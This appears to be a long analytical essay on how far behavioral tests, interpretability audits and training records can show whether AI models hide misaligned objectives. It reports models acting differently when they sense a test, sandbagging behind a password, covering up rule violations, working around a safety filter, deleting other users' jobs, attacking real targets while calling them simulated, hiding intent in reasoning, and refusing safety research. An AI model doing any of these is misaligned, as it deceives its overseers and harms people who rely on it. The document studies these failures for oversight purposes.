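A model shows evaluation awareness when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI said in a recent post that this ability grows with each generation of its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more readily notice synthetic data, obstacles that look designed to provoke them, and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so they may recognize a test environment that an earlier generation took for real.

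Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, contrary to the worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching. They tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's summary. The models mentioned in their reasoning that this was a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

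Results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, the finding means that a regulator cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that it always raises the score.

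Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. These figures come from the model's system card, as quoted in cheema's (2026) forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator equipped with interpretability tools produced them, so Anthropic is already using internal evidence to judge how far to trust its behavioral tests. Cheema objects that the company hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behavior. Without that estimate, readers know the audit has a problem but can't adjust for it.

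A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) used a task set up to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The writer did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

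The UK institute ran into the same difficulty at larger scale. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each one attacked somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of the attack in 60% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1%. The investigators could not confidently credit this apparent improvement to better alignment, because the newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

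The result for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may overstate what it would do if it took the situation to be real. It reached the last stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even during real use. Mythos 5, for example, called its targets simulated while it was attacking real people.

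An earlier study from the institute was careful and found no confirmed sabotage, but it still left doubt. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A grading program flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample of them judged all of those to be false alarms. Two of the models often refused to help with safety research, and the testers met the same refusals twice in their own daily work.

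In the sabotage tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written-out reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. Souly and colleagues warn that they might still have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught, so a well-resourced public evaluator could not rule out the concealing model of premise 2.

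Counting how often models say they are being tested is a rough way to measure their awareness of it, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the underlying ability to recognise tests as rising. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts from a set of tests for scheming, it identified 99.99% of them as tests. While taking those tests, it had said so in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

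Researchers can also alter a model's awareness of being tested instead of counting how often the model mentions it. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes suppressing one internal representation linked to testing. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, while random control interventions had much smaller effects. This is fairly direct evidence that recognising the test had been improving the model's behavior.

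*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. This is a bad sign for rules built on fixed question banks, which are among the easiest tests to recognise.

A model's awareness of being tested also weakens capability tests, because the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that if nobody notices, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards and too little monitoring.

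### Better tests

Defenders of behavioral testing can accept all of this and reply that it is an argument for better tests. They can cite some good results.

Testers can try harder to draw out bad behavior. OpenAI now gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. None of these findings required examining the models' internals. In the formula, stronger elicitation raises $q$, but it lowers $c$ only if it also exposes models that would have hidden their bad behavior in every ordinary test.

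Realistic tests address $c$ more directly, since a model that cannot tell a test from real use has no basis for behaving differently. Souly and colleagues built a simulation that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On ordinary tasks, the best of the models they asked could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognise, mostly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. A more realistic setting doesn't solve that problem, because testing how a model would act with great power requires offering it great power, and the model may reasonably find the offer suspicious.

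Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, used real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They took anonymised conversations from a released model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2, asked to judge, classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as tests in six sets of traditional tests.

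They also checked their forecasts against what happened after release, which few testers do. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehavior correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was on average no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

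Outsiders can use a version of the method. When it was repeated with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. The method probably provides the best evidence now available about common misbehavior in ordinary chat. It provides little evidence about a hidden objective that would affect behavior only in situations no past user has created.

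Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss, because real use contains situations that testers did not think of. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the difference between behavior in tests and in real use for this reason. This evidence comes too late for the first release decision, but it can inform the next one. It also depends on graders who can read a model's intentions in its written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

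### Stating a test's assumptions

Developers can at least write down what a test leaves open. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that rules based on evaluations should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts should review the justifications.

For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions. The first is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The second is that the test tasks are good proxies, so a model that fails them would also fail at the dangerous task. The third is that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs appear early enough for someone to act before the dangerous capability emerges.

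Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the first three assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators can work with experts who know what attackers know, and can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. When the danger is the model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify the assumptions about proxies and full abilities. A model might find a route to harm that no human considered, or underperform on purpose.

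Barnett and Thiergart would halt the development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold, but they also think nobody can currently justify several of those assumptions. Together these positions come close to a ban on advancing such systems. A legislator who doesn't want that could still adopt the proposal's disclosure requirement. Measure 7.2 of the EU Code already partly covers this by requiring a developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. A list of assumptions about each test would make that statement easier for an outsider to challenge.

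### What would show that tests are enough

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden-objective failures before release without any internal evidence. Waiting for this result is problematic because nobody knows how many hidden objectives there were to catch.

In an auditing game, auditors look for a property that others have deliberately trained into a model. This avoids the problem because the organisers already know what the auditors should find. One team would train hidden objectives into some models, teach those models to conceal them from the tests in use, and mix in ordinary models so that auditors could not succeed by flagging every model. Auditors with black-box access would then judge which models had hidden objectives. The share of concealing models they missed would be an estimate of $c$.

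If the auditors caught all of 59 independently made concealing models, with few false alarms, the calculation at the start of this section would let them claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 20 models of that kind. The claim might not hold for objectives that arise by accident in training, which may be harder to find than planted ones. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share one base model and 14 behaviors, so they amount to far fewer than 56 independent trials.

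## Internal model audits and what they have found

Auditors read a model's activations to catch models that behavioral tests miss. Activations are the thousands of unlabeled numbers that a large language model computes at every layer for each word or part of a word it processes. Auditors can interpret these numbers in several ways, but only some of these methods show whether the model uses what the auditor found.

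### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on a model's activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe one for deception. The auditor tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, adds a true or false statement, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

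and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the score is high for the dishonest character and low for the honest one. The auditor can then score new conversations word by word, average the results and flag any conversation above a threshold.

A high probe score shows that the model's activations resemble those it had while playing a dishonest character. It does not prove deception, because the probe may have learned something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the training examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise notes that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A low score shows only that this probe, trained on these examples, found no match. The model may represent another kind of deception differently.

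### Activation patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an auditor can change it and watch the effect. In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on two inputs, A and B, that differ in one respect. To check for a secret loyalty to one government, they might be the same policy question asked about two countries. The auditor saves the activations from A, runs B again with one activation swapped for its saved counterpart, and measures how far the answer moves towards the answer to A:

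$$r = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B}.$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the answer, such as the probability that it takes the government's side. If $r$ is near 1, the swapped activation accounts for most of the difference between the two answers. If $r$ is near 0, this activation alone accounts for little of it, but another part of the model may carry the same information.

Steering is a related technique in which the auditor adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and lets the model continue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a steering experiment on an early version of the model. Researchers took transcripts in which it had done something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue under steering. Directions associated with positive emotions made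 destructive actions more likely, while those associated with negative emotions or rigorous thinking made them less likely.

Directions associated with rule-breaking encouraged it in some contexts, but in others they made the violation more salient, which led to caution or refusal. An auditor can't tell which effect such a direction is having just by observing that it is active.

Steering can also produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their AuditBench models towards honesty, the models often reported misalignment they did not have.

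### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe or a patch, the auditor needs to have something specific in mind. A sparse autoencoder can suggest what to look for. Neural networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary:

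$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are directions in the dictionary and the $f_i$ are their strengths, most of which training pushes to zero. Each direction is a feature, which a person or another model labels by reading the passages where it is most active.

An active feature is evidence that the model is processing something related to the feature's label, but the relation can be loose. When Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training transcripts for features linked to deception and unsafe behavior, it had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. An inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because the dictionary may have no feature that represents it well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known defects in these dictionaries: some features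 never activate, some duplicate each other, some concepts split across several features, and retraining from a different random start can yield different features.

Anthropic also trains a version of the model, which it calls an activation verbalizer, to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The company warns that these descriptions may contain invented details, but it treats a concept that recurs across several words as solid evidence.

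Feature activations and the verbalizer's descriptions can give different impressions of the same event. In one session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features related to secrecy and policy violation became active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check and did not show that the model considered this wrong.

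### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor can also run the same texts through versions of a model from before and after a stage of training and compare their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent did this. The agent inferred the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

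A clear difference between the two versions shows that training changed how the model handles some subject. If there is no difference, the auditor still cannot rule out a tendency that the earlier version already had. For example, Anthropic found that many of Mythos Preview's overly aggressive behaviors were already present in the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant.

The experiments are also easier than a real audit. Training on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a developer's full training changes many things at once. Anthropic had some success tracing aggressive behavior to training data that rewarded it, but found it hard to attribute the changes to more general internal mechanisms.

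### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. The model pursued high scores from the system grading it, even when this was not what its users wanted. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

The teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that failed, and Seth and Sankarapu present this as a success for interpretability. But the losing team also lacked the training data, which could have revealed the objective by itself. The game is good evidence that deeper access helps auditors. It does not show how much of the advantage came from examining the model's internals, and it involved only one model.

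The same work introduced a purely behavioral technique that later proved useful. An auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal things the model has learned to withhold when answering as the assistant.

### A game the auditors lost

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made their game harder. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, a blue team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes.

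The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model, Cedar, and flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

Most of the mistakes came from behavioral evidence. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its errors looked genuine. One of the harmless models was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the blue team found its behavior suspicious.

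The probes had pointed to Cedar, the only model with high deception scores across many tests. Analysis after the game confirmed that the scores were higher when Cedar was underperforming than when it had the password. But the blue team did not rely on the probes, because it could not establish what they had detected and had good reason to doubt them. Some models habitually used double negatives, which set off the probes despite being unrelated to deception. The probe on the other sandbagging model failed a validation check. One harmless model looked deceptive only because the team had calibrated its probe on a small, unrepresentative set of conversations.

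The most effective method was to train the model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This required access to the weights but no interpretability. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, which is closer to a developer trying to fool evaluators than to a goal that arises by accident. The result is still relevant to how regulators might use probes, because a correct probe reading had no effect when the auditors could not justify trusting it.

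### Internal tools in AuditBench

AuditBench replaces human teams with an automated investigator, so researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary chat access and one extra tool at a time. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

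| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

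The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference for models that learned from example conversations. When the training explicitly penalised confessions, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. A hidden objective in a real model would probably not come with documents describing it, so the harder cases may be more informative.

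Sparse autoencoders added little overall, although they clearly helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this about one such model in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features from an autoencoder, but two of the behavioral tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

Some failures came from the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good lead, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. But planted behaviors may again be easier cases than those in a real audit.

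Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark measures how often an investigator finds one but not how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### How good deception probes are

The best-known results for deception probes look much better. Seth and Sankarapu report AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 and detection of 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

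*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. The researchers measured false positives on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which is easier to tell apart from deception than honest answers in similarly tense situations. They considered the probes promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

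Even with these numbers, most alarms could be false. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive ones and falsely flags 1% of the honest ones would raise about 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The probe could still help people choose which conversations to read, but a single alarm would be weak evidence that the model was deceptive.

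Later work shows how much a probe's detection rate depends on the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, well within the range above. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed Gemini's work, so it detected signs of deception in what Gemini had written and done, not in Gemini's internals.

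Probes can also fail when the wording changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, got AUROC scores of at least 0.998 on clean data, but performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training the probes on varied styles restored the score to about 0.98, even for styles they had not seen, so narrow training data caused much of the weakness. Kumar also found that no single direction in the activations captures deception well, and that probes did not transfer reliably between domains.

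Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Their best universal probe improved on the baseline score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they are worried about and build a probe for it. This is practical for monitoring a known risk, such as a customer-service model that misstates refund terms, but an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective does not know which kind of deception to choose.

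### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has used internal methods in its assessments of several 2026 models and reported the results in their system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks. To check whether behavioral tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could be trusted, Anthropic repeated several of them while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. It also compared the model's internals across versions. The full assessment found increases in some kinds of misaligned behavior, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but Anthropic wrote that none rose to a level that affected its deployment assessment.

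The company went further with Mythos Preview by regularly sampling transcripts from training and measuring how active certain features became, including features for deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Another model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while Mythos Preview searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded.

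Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid detection.

Anthropic also used internal methods in deciding whether to allow Mythos Preview into its employees' programming tools. It held the model back for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen assessments, including an automated behavioral audit in which they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic lifted the block.

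The review missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only during monitored internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to stop a particular evaluation job, and it took down everyone else's similar jobs. Anthropic attributes the miss partly to the short review window and to the difficulty of simulating long working sessions. Interpretability was more useful for understanding what had happened afterwards. When early versions covered up rule violations, features associated with concealment were active even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was aware of the deception.

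Anthropic then limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but it says this was largely because of the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of the later Mythos 5 indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, and the company released the model. According to All Things How, Anthropic also disclosed that suppressing another model's awareness of being tested increased deception more than it had in earlier models, and that the company had not fully resolved this finding before release.

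None of these cards describes a release that internal evidence stopped or delayed. Such cases may still exist, because a company may not publish a card for a model it abandons or retrains. The cards do describe internal evidence changing how a model was trained and how the company interpreted its behavioral tests.

### The case that the methods are immature

Seth and Sankarapu, who want rules to make room for internal evidence, agree that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself. They cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did no better than random baselines. These results are a problem because autoencoders were supposed to let auditors discover concepts they had not thought of, while a probe requires someone to choose the concept and label the examples.

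Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have responded to such results with "pragmatic" interpretability. They choose a safety problem and judge each method by whether it helps with that problem, instead of trying to reverse-engineer how a whole model works. The change is a serious setback for the hope that auditors could soon read a model's objectives directly from its weights. It is sometimes cited as evidence that the field has failed, but it is compatible with using probes or before-and-after comparisons for narrower purposes. Seth and Sankarapu list these two methods and activation patching as evidence to add to pre-release testing, and leave out autoencoders.

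Knowing what a model represents also does not guarantee that anyone can correct its behavior. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Basu and colleagues that found, in one clinical setting, a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting a hazard in the model's internal representations and the model's output. The model often had the information but did not give the right answer. This counts against interpretability as a way of fixing models, but its meaning for auditing is less clear. The study suggests that auditors can detect things the output does not reveal. But it also means that finding information inside a model is a poor guide to what the model will do with it.

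Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should not make interpretability the decisive condition for deployment. They compare AI with surgery, where hospitals do not need a theory of how a surgeon thinks and instead rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and the power to withdraw permission to operate. The comparison works well for a system that reads X-rays, because people can check its results and withdraw the system if they get worse. It works less well for a model with a hidden objective, which may have an excellent record until it acts on that objective.

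In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the field but complain that much of its research uses small models and simplified tasks, and often fails to compare its methods with simpler alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark that does make this comparison, prompting and further training often controlled a model's behavior better than interpretability methods. Most methods also need access to weights and activations, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable models, so few people can try to reproduce a developer's findings. Yet Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimizing for.

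*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* describes what a complete audit would involve. It sets eight requirements, which together cover the following work:

- Experts in the field where the model will be used define the safety properties that matter, such as a medical model basing its diagnosis on the symptoms.
- Technical auditors locate the circuits responsible, meaning the connected parts of the model that carry out the relevant computation, and validate that they have found the right ones.
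- The auditors translate their explanation into terms the experts understand, with an estimate of how much of the model's behavior it covers.
- If somebody corrects the model, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check it for side effects.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the requirements. They cannot locate circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate findings faithfully into the experts' concepts while stating how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers. The second failure is particularly serious for claims that a model has no harmful behavior, because an auditor who has explained an unknown share of the behavior has no basis for ruling out harm in the rest.

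### Claims an internal audit can support today

Internal methods are most useful when auditors already have a specific event to explain. If a model deletes a database, auditors can look at which representations were active, change them, and see whether the model still deletes it. If the changes consistently affect the outcome, that supports the claim that those representations contributed to the deletion in that situation. Concluding that the model "knew" it was breaking a rule requires further interpretation, as the permissions incident showed.

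An audit can also provide evidence about the quality of a behavioral test. Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral test suite, Mythos Preview internally represented the possibility that it was in a test without saying so. Suppressing that awareness can show whether the awareness made the model look safer than it was. The size of any increase in bad behavior is a less reliable guide to how the model would behave in real use, because suppression may disturb other parts of the model.

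For monitoring, a developer can claim that a probe catches a certain share of a defined kind of deception at a certain false-positive rate. The claim holds for text similar to what the developer tested the probe on. If the subject or writing style changes, the developer needs to measure both rates again.

An audit can also provide leads about a suspected hidden behavior. In AuditBench, a feature related to AI regulation led the investigator to ask questions that exposed a bias. The feature alone was not proof of the bias, but the behavioral evidence confirmed it, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the questions.

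A clean audit is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective. On the hardest AuditBench models, the investigator found the hidden behavior in an average of 22.2% of runs across all tools. If an auditor had that success rate and never accused an innocent model, a clean audit should lower a 10% estimate of the chance of a hidden objective to only about 8%. Even this assumes a better auditor than the blue team that examined Cedar, since that team accused every innocent model it was given.

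## Training records and arguments about a model's tendencies

An auditor who examines only a finished model has to infer what training did to it. A training record can show this more directly and help a reader decide how far to trust other evidence. For example, if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, its developer may have made it safer or may simply have trained it to pass. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, has said that only training data and logs can show which happened.

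### What a useful record contains

| Item | Contents | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, what the developer filtered out, and what it generated itself | Whether the model learned from examples of a behavior, or from the tests later used to judge it |
| Reward signals | Each grader's code and instructions, the information it received, and the scores it gave | Whether training rewarded cheating or deception |
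| Stages | The order of training, with saved copies of the model (checkpoints) | When a tendency appeared and which change probably caused it |
| Failures and fixes | Misbehavior during training and what the developer did about it | Whether the developer removed a tendency or only its visible signs |

The reward signals need the most detail. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a grader gives full marks to a programming agent that falsely claims to have run its tests. The summary "we rewarded the model for completing programming tasks" would be accurate but would not show that the grader had rewarded a lie, so readers need sample attempts with their scores.

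Testers can use records of earlier failures to decide what to look for. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who knew this could check whether the finished model still leaves such notes.

It also matters how the developer fixed a failure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a written policy against covert actions before acting. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A reader with the training record would know that training had targeted this behavior, and would ask whether o3 had become more honest or better at recognising tests.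 A reader who saw only the 0.4% might conclude that o3 was naturally honest. To investigate, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when they removed statements that the situation was a test, and decreased when they added them. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models thinking they were being tested.

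### Whether training shaped the model's written reasoning

Many leading models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it because models often state their intentions there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of models that write "Let's hack" when they plan to subvert a task.

How much anyone can trust a model's written reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. Suppose a grader sees the reasoning along with the finished work and deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the deduction by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Both earn the same score, so training can reinforce either. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in this way, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. The company recommended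 against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. A developer that doesn't want users to see the raw reasoning can have a separate model summarise it.

Two developers could therefore both report that none of 100,000 transcripts contains reasoning about deceiving anyone, and one result could be much weaker evidence than the other. In the formula for clean test results, training against the reasoning raises $c$, the chance that a deceptive model conceals its deception every time. A reader can't tell from the transcripts which result is weaker, and needs to know what information each grader received.

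Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Redwood Research argues that this training significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave, though the 8% figure does not show that the model learned to hide its intentions.

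The accident is also a reason for training records to cover what happened, not only what the developer intended. Anthropic employees could have sincerely written "our graders do not see the reasoning" and been wrong. A log of each grader's inputs would have contained evidence of the mistake.

A behavioral test can provide a partial check. Researchers from three universities and OpenAI built CoT-Control, a set of more than 14,000 tasks with instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. Success rates were much higher, from 37.8% to 69.3%, for instructions about the final output. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 noted that it had already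 used the word, then used it four more times.

Low scores suggest that these models would struggle to disguise their reasoning on purpose. But the test measures whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning. If training against a grader has already removed certain thoughts from the text, the model can leave them out without being instructed to, so a low score can't replace the training record.

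Factors unrelated to grading can also make a model's reasoning misleading. Mythos 5, which called its targets simulated while attacking real people, also wrote that it was in a simulation when it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic says the environment contained clear evidence that the model was on the real internet.

### Checking a record

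A developer could falsify a training record or make a mistake in it. The cheapest check detects later changes to the record. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of each log entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint, signs the latest fingerprint, and regularly deposits it with an outsider. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The technique is decades old and costs almost nothing compared with a training run. OpenAI has proposed a related measure, write-once storage for agents' transcripts, partly to make it harder for agents to hide what they have done, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Neither measure can show that an entry was accurate when it was written or that the log is complete.

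Outsiders can look for such problems if they can compare the record with the code, the data and the model. OpenAI is piloting this with four organisations under agreements signed in November 2026. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, a total of about two person-years of skilled labour. UA.News reports that they will get relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. They could check whether episodes in which a model deceived someone earned high rewards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

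OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. These are serious gaps for checking a training record, because a log may show that a team changed a reward while the reason exists only in a conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

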